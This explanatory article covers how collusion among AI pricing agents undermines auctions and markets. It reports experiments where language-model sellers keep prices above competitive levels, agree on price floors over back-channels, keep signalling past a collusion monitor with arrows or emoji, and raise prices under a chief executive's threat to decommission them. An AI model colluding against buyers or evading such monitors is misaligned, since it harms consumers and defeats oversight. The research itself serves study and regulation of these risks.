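# Collusion among AI agents and the mechanisms that assume independent participants

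## What does a mechanism assume about the people or programs that use it?

Collusion among AI agents is coordinated behaviour by software agents that benefits the group at the expense of others, such as the seller in an auction or the buyers in a market. Auctions, markets, votes and peer-checking schemes (in which participants grade one another's work) come with proofs or promises of good results, which usually assume that each participant decides for itself. Economists worked out most of these proofs with human bidders and firms in mind, but the mathematics applies equally to programs because it refers only to what each participant wants, knows and can do. Whether programs satisfy the assumptions is a separate question, and answering it requires a clear list of them.

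### Games, equilibria and the second-price auction

In economics, a game is any situation in which several participants choose actions and each one's result depends on what all of them choose. A Nash equilibrium is a set of strategies from which no participant gains by deviating alone, though several might gain by deviating together. For example, two shops that both charge the competitive price are in equilibrium if neither can earn more by changing its own price, even though both would earn more by raising their prices together.

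A mechanism is a set of rules that turns participants' reports or bids into an outcome and payments. The designer chooses the rules, works out how participants will behave under them, and judges the rules by the result.

The sealed-bid second-price auction is the standard example. Each bidder submits one sealed bid for an object, and the highest bidder wins but pays the second-highest bid. The economist William Vickrey set out the argument for it in *Counterspeculation, Auctions, and Competitive Sealed Tenders* (1961). Suppose three bidders value an object at 10, 8 and 5, meaning the most each could pay without a loss. If all three bid their values, the first bidder wins, pays 8 and gains 2. The other two pay nothing and gain nothing.

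Bidding one's true value is the best choice here. Suppose a bidder values the item at *v* and the highest bid among the others is *m*. Winning is worth *v* − *m* and losing is worth 0. The bidder's own bid determines only whether it wins, because the winner pays *m* regardless of its own bid.

- If *m* is below *v*, winning is profitable. A bid of *v* wins. A higher bid wins at the same price, and a lower bid either changes nothing or throws the profit away.
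- If *m* is above *v*, winning means a loss. A bid of *v* avoids it. A lower bid also loses the auction, and a higher bid either changes nothing or wins at a price above the object's worth.
- If *m* equals *v*, winning and losing are both worth 0.

So no bid does better than *v*. A mechanism is called dominant-strategy truthful when reporting the truth is best for each individual participant, whatever the others do.

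In the more familiar first-price auction, the winner pays its own bid. A bidder who bids its full value can never profit, so everyone bids less than their value, and the best amount to hold back depends on the rivals. Vickrey showed that if *N* bidders draw their values uniformly from the range 0 to 1, the equilibrium is for each to bid (*N* − 1)/*N* of its value, or two thirds with three bidders. This rule is best only for a bidder who has counted the rivals correctly, knows roughly how their values vary, and expects them to follow the same rule. Vickrey considered it a practical merit of the second-price auction that bidders don't need to research any of this.

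He also attached a condition to his argument, in a parenthesis: "the absence of collusion among bidders".

### Four assumptions in one phrase

"Independent participants" is shorthand for at least four different assumptions, and a setting can satisfy some of them while it violates others:

1. Each participant decides alone, with no binding deals and no side payments (money passed between participants outside the mechanism).
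2. Participants have private values, and those values come from independent draws.
3. Each identity in the mechanism belongs to a distinct party.
4. Today's play has no bearing on tomorrow's.

Vickrey described how a side payment could defeat his auction. A corrupt sales agent and the top bidder show the top bid to the second bidder, pay that bidder to keep quiet, and set the price at the third-highest bid. In his example, the price drops from 8 to 5, which leaves 3 for the agent and the two bidders to share.

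The assumption about values is that they are both private and independent. A value is private if nothing the other bidders know would change it, and values are independent if learning one gives no clue to the others. The truthfulness proof above needs only privacy, since it does not use probabilities. Two bidding programs that rely on the same market data may produce closely correlated values, and each should still bid its own value. Values are not private when other bidders hold information about what the object is worth. In an auction for drilling rights, for example, one bidder's geological survey is relevant to everyone, so a bidder does not know its own *v*. *A Theory of Auctions and Competitive Bidding* (Milgrom and Weber, 1982) studies a model in which the winner's payoff may depend on the preferences of others and on the object's intrinsic qualities. In that model, the ordinary ascending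 auction brings higher average prices than the second-price auction, although the two formats are equivalent with private values.

Mechanism designers usually assume that each identity is a distinct party, but they seldom say so. *The Cost of Sybils, Credible Commitments, and False-Name Proof Mechanisms* (Mazorra Roig and Della Penna, 2023) points out that the usual theory in effect assumes an extra identity costs an infinite amount. In its example, participants share a reward of 10 in proportion to the number of names they register, and each name costs 0.1. Someone who faces three other names expects 2.4 from registering once and 3.8 from registering twice. In a second-price auction for one object, a bidder gains nothing from a second name, because an extra bid can only raise the price it pays. But a seller can gain by bidding under a false name. If the highest bid is above 9.9 and the second-highest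 is 8, a false bid of 9.9 raises the seller's revenue from 8 to 9.9. To prevent this, Vickrey proposed that a trustworthy third party hold all the bids and hand them over at the same moment. The assumption that each identity is a distinct party is weaker for software than for people because, as *Mapping Human Anti-collusion Mechanisms to Multi-agent AI Systems* (Idowu, Almasoud and Alfahid, 2026) notes, a developer can fork, modify or restart an agent at almost no cost.

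The assumption that each sale stands alone can fail even without collusion. Vickrey considered a seller who offers two identical objects one after the other, each by second-price auction, to bidders who want only one. A bidder who loses the first sale can still win the second, so winning the first is worth less than the object itself. With *N* bidders and values spread evenly upward from zero, the equilibrium bid in the first sale is (*N* − 2)/(*N* − 1) of the bidder's value. With three bidders, for example, a bidder whose value is 10 bids 5. Truthful bidding is therefore a dominant strategy when either sale is held alone, but not when the two are held in sequence. Repetition also lets participants respond to what their rivals did in earlier rounds, which can help them form a cartel.

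### Which guarantee rests on which assumption

Designers offer three main kinds of guarantee. Dominant-strategy truthfulness is the strongest. Bayesian truthfulness is weaker. It makes honest reporting best on average for a participant who has correct beliefs about how the others' values vary and expects them to report honestly too. The third is a bound on lost welfare, often called the "price of anarchy". It guarantees that the total value participants get in the worst equilibrium falls short of the best possible total by less than some fraction.

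| Guarantee | Each decides alone | Independent private values | One party per identity | No link to tomorrow |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dominant-strategy truthfulness | Not needed for one bidder's best choice | Private, yes; independent, no | Depends on the mechanism | Needed |
| Bayesian truthfulness | Needed | Needs a known distribution, usually with independent draws | Needed | Needed |
| Bounds on lost welfare | Needed | Depends on the theorem | Needed | Needed |

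The top-left entry is easy to misread. Write *u*ᵢ for bidder *i*'s gain, *v*ᵢ for its true value, *b*ᵢ for any other bid it might make, and *b*₋ᵢ for the list of everyone else's bids. Dominant-strategy truthfulness is the inequality

*u*ᵢ(*v*ᵢ, *b*₋ᵢ) ≥ *u*ᵢ(*b*ᵢ, *b*₋ᵢ) for every *b*ᵢ and every *b*₋ᵢ.

A lone honest bidder can rely on the guarantee even if all the others collude, because it doesn't depend on how they chose their bids. Suppose the bidders with values 8 and 5 conspire against the first bidder, who values the object at 10. The first bidder should still bid 10, whether the other two both bid 9 or both bid 11. If they bid 9, the first bidder wins and pays 9. If they bid 11, the first bidder loses, but winning would have cost more than the object is worth.

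The inequality does not cover what a group can gain together. Suppose the bidders with values 10 and 8 cooperate, and the second bids 0. The price falls from 8 to 5, and their combined gain rises from 2 to 5. This is consistent with the theorem, because the second bidder gets nothing from the auction whether it bids 8 or 0. Its partner gets the whole benefit of the false bid and can pay it a share afterwards. To rule this out, a mechanism would have to be group-strategyproof, a separate and much more demanding property, which means that no coalition (a group that chooses its reports jointly) can misreport so that a member gains and none loses.

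*SoK* (Sun, Xiong and colleagues, 2026), a survey of infrastructure through which AI agents hire and pay one another, lists incentive compatibility and collusion resistance as separate requirements. A mechanism is incentive compatible if truthful reporting is optimal, and collusion resistant if it limits what a coalition can gain by coordinating. Several of the classical mechanisms the survey assesses are proven to resist manipulation by a single participant, in some cases even one with many identities. The survey finds that these results do not extend to collusion among distinct participants without an additional bound on what a coalition can gain.

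Bayesian guarantees are more fragile, because collusion by some participants undermines them for honest ones too. The first-price auction shows this clearly, although it is not truthful. An honest bidder who sees two rival names bids two thirds of its value. If one party controls both names, the bidder has only one rival, and the equilibrium bid is half its value. A bidder with a value of 10 therefore reasons correctly from the wrong number of rivals and bids about 6.7 instead of 5.

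Welfare bounds hold for equilibria, where nobody gains by deviating alone. A coalition that enforces its own deals can settle on joint actions that are not an equilibrium of the original game, so the bounds may not apply. A bound can also hold without protecting the victim. When the bidders with values 10 and 8 cooperate, the object still goes to the person who values it most, so no welfare is lost, but the seller receives 5 instead of 8.

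### Two meanings of collusion

"Collusion" can mean an outcome or a kind of strategy. In the outcome sense, sellers collude when their prices are too high. Economists use the neutral term "supracompetitive" for any price above the one-shot Nash equilibrium price, whatever its cause. The collusion index, a common yardstick, measures only the outcome, not the strategy behind it, on a scale from 0 for the competitive Nash outcome to 1 for that of a perfect cartel or monopoly.

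Harrington (2019), in *Developing Competition Law for Collusion by Autonomous Artificial Agents*, defines collusion in the stricter, strategy sense, as the use of strategies that reward a firm for keeping to the supracompetitive outcome and punish it for departing. In his simplest example, a firm charges a high price as long as every firm has done so in the past, and reverts to the competitive price for good once any firm undercuts. If all firms adopt this rule, each gives up the quick profit from undercutting because it expects low profits afterwards. Harrington compares the arrangement to a contract that no court enforces. The penalty must be severe enough to deter undercutting, and carrying it out must be in the other firms' interest. High prices alone are not collusion in this sense. For example, firms that persuade a government to impose a price floor are not colluding, even though prices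 rise.

With human firms the two senses mostly coincide, since it is hard to see why a firm would keep its price above the profitable level unless it feared a reaction. Learning programs can fit one sense without the other. Q-learning is a simple trial-and-error algorithm that keeps a running estimate of the value of each action in each situation. *Algorithmic collusion under asynchronous price updating* (2026) notes that Q-learning sellers with no memory can still arrive at high prices, even though they cannot punish a rival for something they cannot remember. Researchers call this "spurious" collusion.

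Even sellers that remember past prices may only appear to punish undercutting. Lopes de Moraes and De Losso (2026), in *Algorithmic Collusion Without Deterrence*, trained 1,024 pairs of Q-learning sellers in a simulated market and then froze what they had learned. The pairs settled at an average collusion index of 0.67. When the researchers forced one seller to undercut for a single period, the rival usually cut its price too, both prices then climbed back, and the undercutting did not pay in 92% of pairs. Earlier researchers had read this pattern as punishment. But in 960 of the 1,024 pairs, the rival also cut its price after a forced price increase, which is hard to explain as punishment for undercutting. The researchers then computed each seller's most profitable plan against its frozen partner, allowing departures that lasted more than one period. On average, that plan would have earned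 17.5% more. High prices persisted because neither program tried the deviations that would have been profitable.

Frick (2026), in *Convergence to collusion in algorithmic pricing*, reports behavior closer to that of a real cartel. He used a more sophisticated learning algorithm that can set any price instead of choosing from a short list, and in 36% of his simulations learned punishments made one-period deviations unprofitable. That figure may overstate how often punishment deters every deviation, because the frozen Q-learning sellers also passed a one-period test in most cases but failed the wider test. Where punishment did not support Frick's high prices, the profit from deviating was typically a few hundredths of a percent, so sellers had little incentive to deviate. The evidence so far includes high prices supported by punishment and high prices without that support, in proportions that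 seem to depend on the algorithm.

The distinction affects both detection and remedies. *Learning to Charge More* (2025) proves that high prices can last forever without retaliation, and warns that an investigator who forces a price cut and looks for retaliation will miss them. A regulator who makes threats slower or less credible will also achieve little where no threat exists. Lopes de Moraes and De Losso found that coordination largely collapsed when they paired frozen sellers from different training runs, with the index falling from 0.67 to 0.13. In their setting, separating sellers that trained together does more than any attempt to weaken punishment, at least until the programs learn again. *The Economics of No-regret Learning Algorithms* (2026) describes a regulator who avoids the question of motive by requiring algorithms from families that provably reach the one-shot equilibrium.

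### What a human cartel needs

Economists usually name four requirements for a cartel in the strict sense: agreement on terms, monitoring, punishment and barriers to entry. The classic source is Stigler's *A Theory of Oligopoly* (1964). He assumed that the few sellers in a concentrated industry would like to act as one monopolist, and asked why they so often fail.

Agreeing on terms is harder than it appears because a cartel rarely has a single price to fix. Buyers differ in the size and urgency of their orders, and Stigler argued that a cartel loses profit if it ignores these differences, so its members usually need a somewhat complex price structure. In tacit collusion, firms reach such an arrangement only by observing each other's actions, without any agreement or message.

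Stigler's theory centred on monitoring. A member who secretly breaks the agreement earns more than one who keeps it, so the agreement lasts only if the others can find out. If a rival has a chance *p* of hearing about any one secret discount, its chance of hearing about at least one of *n* discounts is 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ. With *p* at only 1%, that is 63% for 100 discounts and over 99.99% for 1,000. A seller can therefore hide a discount to one large buyer far more easily than discounts to many small ones, and Stigler predicted that cartel members would keep to the agreed price with small buyers and undercut it for large ones. He also called publicly opened sealed bids "the ideal instrument for the detection of price-cutting". Governments publish bids to keep procurement honest, but this also lets cartel members see whether anyone has broken the agreement.

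When prices are hidden, a firm has to infer cheating from its own lost sales, but sales also fluctuate for innocent reasons. Stigler calculated how much business a cheater could take before a rival would reasonably suspect it. With two sellers and 20 regular buyers, 95% of whom normally return to the same seller, the cheater can add 6.9% to its sales. With 100 buyers the figure is 3.1%, because random variation is proportionally smaller with more buyers. With 20 buyers who return only 80% of the time, it is 12.6%. *Introduction to Stigler's Theory of Oligopoly* (2016) explains that a firm that accuses a rival too early may start a costly price war over bad luck, so it must average its sales over many weeks, and over a longer period if they vary more.

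In Stigler's account, cartel members punish a price cut mostly by matching it, which removes the cheater's advantage. If they detect cuts slowly or miss some, the cartel has to keep its price close to the competitive level so that members gain little by cheating. Fixed market shares would work better, since a firm that cannot expand has no reason to undercut, but they may require side payments, and investigators can find traces of them in output records.

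Barriers to entry help sustain collusion, because high prices attract newcomers who have made no commitment to collude. Idowu and colleagues cite research on French mobile telephony, where three operators had coordinated for years to avoid offering low-cost plans. In 2012 a fourth operator, Free Mobile, entered the market, and all three launched low-cost brands to keep their customers.

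## How do software agents come to collude without being told to?

Much of the evidence comes from one small pricing game. Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues (2020), in *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion*, used it to test whether programs could learn to collude by trial and error, and Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer (2024), in *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models*, later gave the same game to language models. Two sellers offer similar products, each of which costs 1 to make. In every round both set a price at the same moment, then see what the other charged. A cheaper product attracts more buyers but never all of them, and some people buy nothing if both products are expensive. Write *A*₁ = *e*^(4(2 − *p*₁)) for the pull of seller 1's product at price *p*₁, and *A*₂ likewise for its rival. In the units Fish and colleagues use, seller 1 sells

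*q*₁ = 100 × *A*₁ / (*A*₁ + *A*₂ + 1)

units and earns (*p*₁ − 1) × *q*₁.

Each seller earns 22.29 a round at the one-shot Nash equilibrium price of 1.47. A monopolist that owned both products would charge 1.92 for each and earn 33.75 on each. The collusion index is 0 at the Nash outcome and 1 at the monopoly outcome.

When two sellers both charge 1.92, each can gain by undercutting the other. By the formula, the best reply to a rival at 1.92 is a price of about 1.66, which earns about 41 for one round, roughly 7 more than staying at 1.92, and leaves the rival with about 20. But if both sellers then charge 1.47 for a single round, the cheater earns 11.46 less in that round than if both had stayed at 1.92. One round of punishment is therefore enough to make undercutting unprofitable if the seller's discount factor δ (the value today of one unit of profit received one period later) is above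 about 0.63. Sellers can sustain high prices in this game with fairly mild threats, if they can learn to make them.

### Learned punishment

Calvano and colleagues let Q-learning programs play. Each program keeps a table with a row for every situation it can face and a column for every price it can charge. The situation is simply the pair of prices from the last round. Each entry estimates the profit, now and later, from charging that price in that situation. After every round the program updates one entry:

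new estimate = (1 − α) × old estimate + α × (profit just earned + δ × best estimate in the new situation)

The learning rate α sets how much weight the latest round gets. The program usually charges the price with the highest estimate, but occasionally picks one at random to gather information.

Punishment can emerge even though nothing in this rule refers to a rival or a threat, because the table has separate rows for rounds in which both programs charged 1.92 and rounds in which one undercut the other. Suppose a program charges 1.66 while its rival charges 1.92. The program earns 41, and its estimate for undercutting rises. The rival is now in a different row, where it may have learned that a low price earns more than staying at 1.92 and losing customers. If the rival cuts its price, both earn less over the next few rounds, and the last term of the formula gradually lowers the first program's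 estimate for undercutting to reflect those rounds. After enough repetitions, that estimate can fall below the one for staying at 1.92.

No theorem guarantees this outcome. Q-learning provably finds the best policy, under certain conditions, when a program learns alone in a stable environment, but here each program's environment includes another program that keeps changing. Calvano and colleagues therefore had to rely on simulation, running 1,000 sessions for each choice of settings. The programs typically settled on prices somewhat below the monopoly price and far above the Nash price, with a collusion index of roughly 0.7 to 0.9. The index was lower but still substantial with three or four sellers.

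Calvano and colleagues didn't treat high prices alone as proof of collusion. They cite earlier simulations by Waltman and Kaymak (2008), in which Q-learning firms chose how much to produce. Those firms restricted output even more when they had no memory of past actions, which suggested that they had failed to learn a good strategy. Calvano and colleagues therefore ran a forced-deviation test, making one firm undercut its rival for one round, as Lopes de Moraes and De Losso later did. The rival cut its own price in response, prices gradually recovered, and the undercutting usually wasn't profitable. They interpreted this as evidence that the algorithms had learned to punish undercutting for a limited time and then return to cooperation.

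Later results from Lopes de Moraes and De Losso weaken that reading. Calvano and colleagues also argued that the distinction matters in practice because firms would soon drop a program that optimizes badly. This assumes that firms can tell when a program optimizes badly, but a seller whose program earns well above the competitive profit has no obvious sign that another plan would have earned more.

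### High prices without threats

*Algorithmic Collusion Without Threats* (Arunachaleswaran, Collina and colleagues, 2024) proves that high prices can persist even if a regulator who believes collusion depends on punishment allows only algorithms that cannot make threats. Competition in the paper's main game is harsher than in the one above, because the seller with the lower price makes the whole sale. Equal prices split it. Production costs nothing and the buyer will pay up to 1, so the monopoly price is 1. Prices move in steps of 1/*k*, and in a one-shot Nash equilibrium neither seller charges more than 2/*k*, which is close to zero when the steps are small.

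The first seller installs a "no-regret" learning algorithm. Regret is how much more an agent would have earned with the best fixed action in hindsight, and a no-regret algorithm guarantees that its average regret per round shrinks toward zero whatever the rival does. The second seller arrives later and draws its price each round from a fixed probability distribution. Because it never reacts to the first seller, it cannot make threats.

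The second seller can pull the learner's price up by choosing its own price at random with the right odds. Suppose it charges 1 with probability 0.37 and otherwise something between 0.37 and 1, with the odds set so that its chance of being above any price *p* in that range is 0.37/*p*. The learner sells only when its price is lower, so charging *p* earns it *p* × 0.37/*p* = 0.37 on average, the same at every price in the range. A slight change to the odds then makes a price just under 1 the most profitable, and the learner drifts there. The learner then wins about 37% of the rounds at nearly the full price, while the second seller wins the rest at lower prices. Each earns about 0.37 a round, so the buyer pays about 0.74 on average. Arunachaleswaran and colleagues report numerical evidence for this figure, which is 2/*e* of the monopoly price, although the fractions they can prove are smaller.

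The result holds for any strategy that earns the second seller at least as much as pricing at random would, so the seller doesn't have to use the exact lottery or work out the mathematics.

If the second seller undercut the learner in every round, it would win nearly every sale for a while, but the learner would then lower its prices too. The second seller does have high regret in the technical sense, because a price just below those the learner actually charged would have earned far more than 0.37 against them. But the learner would not have kept charging those prices if it had been undercut. A stricter "no-swap-regret" algorithm also guarantees that the learner could not have gained by replacing every use of one price with another. If the learner uses one, some fixed lottery forms a Nash equilibrium with it, so neither seller can gain by switching to any other algorithm. Economists usually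 explain high prices by threats or by somebody's failure to optimize, and neither explanation fits this case well.

One can answer that a learning algorithm that lowers its price whenever a rival does will deter price cuts as a threat would, even though nobody designed it to. Jason Hartline, a computer scientist at Northwestern University, makes a different objection in Quanta Magazine's *The Game Theory of How Algorithms Can Drive Up Prices*. He argues that collusion requires at least two sellers, so each seller must be able to avoid it by acting alone. He would permit only no-swap-regret algorithms, since two of them facing each other end up at competitive prices. Aaron Roth, who co-wrote the proof, replies that a fixed lottery is a reasonable way for an online seller to set prices, and that having regret may just mean being "kind of dumb", which has never been illegal.

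Both points seem partly right. Hartline's argument is stronger under the strict definition of collusion, because neither seller rewards or punishes the other, but the buyer still pays 0.74. Hartline's remedy also works only if it binds every seller in the market, including those that don't think of their pricing as an algorithm.

### Language models told only to make a profit

Q-learning is extremely slow. With 15 possible prices and a memory of one round, two sellers face 225 situations, so each seller's program keeps a table of 3,375 entries and updates one entry per round. A third seller raises the number of entries to 50,625. In Calvano and colleagues' experiments, behavior took hundreds of thousands of rounds to settle, though prices began to rise much earlier. At one price a day, 500,000 rounds would take more than 1,300 years, and at one price a minute, just under a year. Fish and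 colleagues add that a competitor can easily exploit such programs once they are in use.

Language models don't need this training, and Fish and colleagues tested whether they would reach high prices anyway. They gave each of two sellers its own copy of GPT-4 and ran the game for 300 rounds. In each round, the model received its production cost, a hint not to price above a certain ceiling, and the last 100 rounds of prices and of its own sales and profits. It also received its notes from the previous round, because it keeps no memory between calls. It then wrote out its reasoning, new notes and a price. It was not given a formula for demand or told that its rival was a computer, and the two models could not exchange messages.

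The instructions called long-run profit the "TOP PRIORITY" and did not mention competitors' reactions. Fish and colleagues tried two endings to these instructions. The first told the model to explore many strategies but avoid actions that undermine profitability. The second also encouraged exploration, including risky or aggressive options, and reminded the model that pricing below the competitor usually increases sales.

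Both versions produced prices above the Nash level, across 21 runs each. With the first ending, profits came close to the monopoly maximum, and some prices exceeded 1.92. With the second, the price averaged 1.69 over the last 50 rounds and each seller earned 28.6 a round, for a collusion index of about 0.55. Changing the emphasis in a sentence or two had a large effect, even though the reminder gave the models no new information. When asked, models with the first ending also answered that a lower price sells more.

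Fish and colleagues also told the models that profit now is always better than profit later. Prices stayed at 1.69, and the models' notes mentioned price wars 1.7 times as often, although in theory a seller that cares less about the future should be harder to deter from undercutting. When only one seller's prompt ended with the reminder about undercutting, both sellers still priced above the Nash level, but the one with the reminder earned more. A firm whose rival uses the less aggressive wording therefore has some reason to include the reminder.

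Newer models behave similarly, though the effect may be weaker. In February 2026 Fish and colleagues repeated the experiment with GPT-5.2 and the first ending. The price averaged 1.79 and profit averaged 27.19, for an index of about 0.43, whereas GPT-4 had come close to 1 with the same words. The median profit corresponds to an index of about 0.60, so some poor runs pulled the average down.

The models' notes may help explain why prices stay high. Of 239 sentences that mentioned a price war, 221 were closer in meaning to avoiding one than to starting one. To test whether such sentences affect behavior, Fish and colleagues rewound runs to an early round, replaced a model's notes, and let it choose again. The new notes had a modest effect. A warning about price wars raised prices by 0.039 on average, about 5% of the monopoly markup, and notes in favor of undercutting lowered them by almost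 the same amount.

The evidence that the models punish undercutting is weaker. Fish and colleagues estimated how each seller's price responds to its rival's price from the previous round. With the first ending, a rival's cut of 0.10 was followed by a cut of about 0.01 in the next round, and the effect then faded by about half each round. With the second ending, the reaction was even smaller. They describe this as consistent with a scheme of rewards and punishments. The direction fits, but the reaction is too small to deter undercutting. If a seller drops from 1.92 to 1.66 for good and its rival reacts at the measured rate, the rival settles at about 1.87, and the seller that cut its price earns about 39 a round instead of 33.75. The estimate comes from ordinary small movements, and a large cut might provoke a much stronger reaction. Still, on these figures, there is better evidence that the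 models are wary of price wars than that they engage in them. The models may resemble the Q-learning sellers that stayed at high prices because neither tried the more profitable move.

Which explanation is right makes little difference to a shop owner. When Fish and colleagues asked ChatGPT whether it would lead a user into collusion with other sellers, it answered that it would not and that price-fixing is illegal and unethical. An owner could ask the same question in good faith, believe the answer, and still end up with prices above the competitive level.

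### When the agents can talk

Fish and colleagues blocked every communication channel between agents except prices. Agents in real businesses often have email, chat or a shared forum, and several experiments have tested how agents use such channels.

Agrawal, Teo and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating LLM Agent Collusion in Double Auctions*, set up a market with five sellers and five buyers, all language models. In a double auction, sellers post asking prices, buyers post bids, and a trade takes place when a bid meets an ask. In this market, the trade price was the midpoint between the two. Each lot of metal cost a seller 80 and was worth 100 to a buyer, so the researchers took 90 as the competitive price. Each session lasted 30 rounds, and in half of the sessions sellers could send one message per round to all the other sellers. The researchers instructed sellers to secure the most profit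 for their company and didn't suggest what the messages were for.

With messaging on, sellers' asking prices stayed above 90 and grew more alike as the session went on. Without messaging, asking prices were no longer above the competitive level after the first ten rounds. A second language model scored each seller's private reasoning for signs of coordination and gave higher scores when messaging was on.

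However, the sellers' total profit was lower with messages, averaging 451 per session against 613 without. The average trade price was higher with messages, at 90.52 against 87.71, so the sellers must have lost sales. Dividing profit by the margin per trade suggests about 43 trades instead of 79, out of a possible 150. Each figure is based on ten sessions and the uncertainty ranges overlap, so the profit gap may be partly chance. Still, the buyers in this market could refuse high prices, and a cartel that holds out for a high price against such buyers can lose more from fewer sales than it gains from a higher margin. The buyers in the game that Fish and colleagues used, by contrast, follow a formula and never bargain.

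Sellers held out for higher prices when their bosses pressured them. Agrawal and colleagues added a message from a chief executive, who threatened to decommission any agent that failed to keep healthy margins. The trade price rose to 96.26, and total profit fell to 378. They also tested a monitor that read the messages, warned sellers they would lose their licenses for colluding, and limited everyone to five characters per message if it found clear collusion. The monitor brought the price down to 86.24, although some sellers kept signaling with a single arrow or an emoji. When sellers faced both the executive and the monitor, the price went back up to 96.16, so the threat of being decommissioned had more effect than the threat of losing a license.

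Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) describes a pricing game among three to eight agents, each with the same wholesale cost and the aim of maximizing its own profit. When the agents had a private back-channel, they began to collude almost at once. In the first round one agent wrote to the others that "a price war just burns everyone's margin", and by round 3 they had explicitly agreed on price floors. After Anthropic removed every direct channel, the agents could still see a public board of listings, and they matched one another's prices to the penny.

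Anthropic calls both results collusion. The first clearly is, at least in the everyday sense of an agreement to keep prices up. The second is harder to judge because Anthropic doesn't report price levels or the number of runs. Sellers with identical costs who compete fiercely also end up with identical prices, just above cost. The agents' prices matched to the penny, which shows that they watched the board and reacted to it, but we would need to know the price level to tell whether buyers paid too much.

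### Results that point the other way

*How language model agents reshape price competition* (Bichler, Hierhager and colleagues, October 2026) provides the most detailed mixed evidence so far. The experiments mainly used a winner-takes-all market with identical products, where the one-shot equilibrium price is close to cost. The researchers first paired seven standard learning algorithms, not including Q-learning, in every combination and ran each market for 10 million rounds. Two copies of UCB, an algorithm that tries options whose payoff is still uncertain, kept prices near the ceiling. Of the 21 markets without UCB, 20 ended at competitive prices. So most ordinary learners do compete in this setting, but they can take a very long time to get there. When both programs learned without using the rival's prices, the median market took about 600,000 rounds to settle.

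Whether language models kept prices high depended on how Bichler and colleagues connected them to the market. In one arrangement, modeled on the earlier experiments, the model set a price every round and received the full record, including its rival's prices. Two sellers run this way kept prices high even when the lower-priced seller got every customer. In another arrangement, the model received a summary of its own results. Every 25 rounds it issued a set of probabilities, and a simple program drew prices from them. Two of these sellers quickly fell to the lowest prices available.

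Bichler and colleagues changed one feature at a time in the game with similar products to find out which difference mattered. Prices stayed high when the models were asked for probabilities instead of a single price. They fell the most when the rival's price was hidden or the history was summarized. Between 96% and 99% of the models' written notes discussed the rival when the model saw raw histories and rival prices, but only 3% to 6% did when it saw neither. Each variant had only five runs and the results varied widely, so the sizes of these effects are uncertain. Their direction agrees with Stigler's view that a cartel depends on monitoring, since a seller can't match a rival's price without seeing it.

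Whether a language model can hold a high price also depends on whether its rival exploits it. In a single run, Bichler and colleagues matched a language model that saw the full record against a simple rule that raises its price one step after a sale and lowers it one step after a round without one. From round 3, the model copied the rule's price exactly. Each tie counted as a sale, so the rule kept raising its price, and both reached the ceiling in round 21. A more capable learner instead stayed a step or two below the language model's price and took 71% of the profits, until the model gave up its high price after about 200 rounds.

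These results show that the same kind of language model can either collude or compete, so neither behavior can be claimed of language models in general. Which one occurs depends on features that a software engineer might choose based on cost, such as how much history to include in each request. The results don't overturn those of Fish and colleagues, which Bichler and colleagues reproduced in the original game.

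### Petrol stations in Germany

All of these markets are simulations with a handful of sellers, mostly stable demand and often identical costs. Fish and colleagues acknowledge that their game leaves out many complexities of real markets, though their results held under random changes in demand and a difference in product quality. Evidence from actual markets is scarcer, since companies rarely disclose what software sets their prices.

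In the best-known field study, *Algorithmic Pricing and Competition*, Assad, Clark and colleagues (2024) examined petrol stations in Germany, where pricing software became widely available in 2017. They had no list of the stations that bought it, so they inferred adoption from abrupt changes in a station's pricing behavior, such as more frequent price changes or faster responses to its neighbors. Margins rose after adoption, but only at stations with competitors nearby. Where two stations shared a local market, margins rose only if both had adopted. The increase took about a year to appear.

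Better demand prediction alone does not easily explain this pattern, because it would also raise profits at stations without local rivals. A gradual rise in margins, found only where both competitors use software, looks more like programs slowly learning to stop undercutting each other. This inference is uncertain, partly because the method may misdate adoption or mistake a new manager for new software. Stations also choose whether to adopt, possibly for reasons connected with their margins. To reduce this problem, Assad and colleagues relied on adoption decisions made at brand headquarters. They could not inspect the programs, so they could not tell whether the higher margins came from programs that learned to punish price cuts, from programs that never tried a profitable cut, or from something no simulation has yet reproduced.

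## Does acting faster make collusion easier?

Software agents can be faster than people in several ways, so it helps to distinguish three lengths of time. The action interval is the time between one move and the next, such as a week for a shop that changes its prices every Sunday. The coordination time is how long agents take to reach high prices. The response time is how long an overseer, such as a competition authority, takes to notice high prices and act on them.

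Economists have mostly studied the action interval, and the usual view is that a shorter one helps a cartel, because a member that cheats has less time to profit before the others react. Friedman and Oprea (2012), in *A Continuous Dilemma*, give the example of ATPCO, a computer system that from the early 1990s let airlines change fares quickly and watch their rivals' fares. According to the US Department of Justice, the system helped airlines keep fares high, which cost consumers up to $2 billion.

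### How patient a cartel member must be

A cartel member that undercuts the others gains now and loses later, so its choice depends on how much it values later profit. Suppose it earns πc in each period while everyone colludes. If it undercuts, it earns πd for one period. The others then go back to the one-shot Nash price for good, which leaves it with πn in every period after that. A payment of 1 in every period, starting now, is worth 1 + δ + δ² + … = 1/(1 − δ) today. Colluding is therefore at least as good as undercutting if

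πc/(1 − δ) ≥ πd + δ × πn/(1 − δ).

Multiplying by 1 − δ and rearranging gives

δ ≥ (πd − πc)/(πd − πn).

In the two-seller game that Fish and colleagues took from Calvano and colleagues, a seller earns 33.75 per round by colluding, about 41 in a round when it cheats, and 22.29 per round when both sellers compete. If the punishment for cheating is permanent, collusion holds only when the discount factor δ is at least 0.39. If the punishment lasts only one round, δ must be at least 0.63, because the cheater loses less profit.

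The action interval affects collusion through δ. If the yearly interest rate is *r* and moves are Δ years apart, then δ = exp(−*r*Δ). At an interest rate of 10%, δ is 0.905 for sellers that set prices once a year and 0.9997 for sellers that set them once a day. Both figures are far above 0.39. These two sellers could sustain the monopoly price even if each had to hold its price for nine years, so they don't need fast software to make their threats strong enough.

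Speed matters more when there are many sellers, because each one's share of the cartel's profit is small compared with what it could take by cheating. Suppose *n* sellers offer an identical product at the same cost, and the cheapest gets every customer. If the monopoly profit is Π, each member of the cartel earns Π/*n*. By undercutting slightly, it earns almost the whole of Π for one period, and nothing after that, because competition drives the price down to cost. The condition becomes

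δ ≥ (Π − Π/*n*)/Π = 1 − 1/*n*,

so the largest possible cartel has 1/(1 − δ) members, rounded down. At an interest rate of 10%, the limits are:

| Sellers set prices | Largest cartel |
|---|---|
| Once a year | 10 |
| Once a month | 120 |
| Once a week | 520 |
| Once a day | 3,650 |
| Once an hour | 87,600 |

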